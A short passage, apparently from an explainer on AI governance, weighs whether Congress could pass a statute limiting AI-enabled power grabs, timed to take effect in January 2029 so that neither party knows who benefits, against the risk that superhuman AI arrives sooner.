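A statute would last longer, but a president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Forethought hopes that leaders will accept limits because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. Congress could use that uncertainty by having the limits take effect in January 2029, when Trump's term ends, since neither party yet knows who will replace him. The delay would make the law easier to pass, but the limits would come too late if superhuman AI arrived before then.
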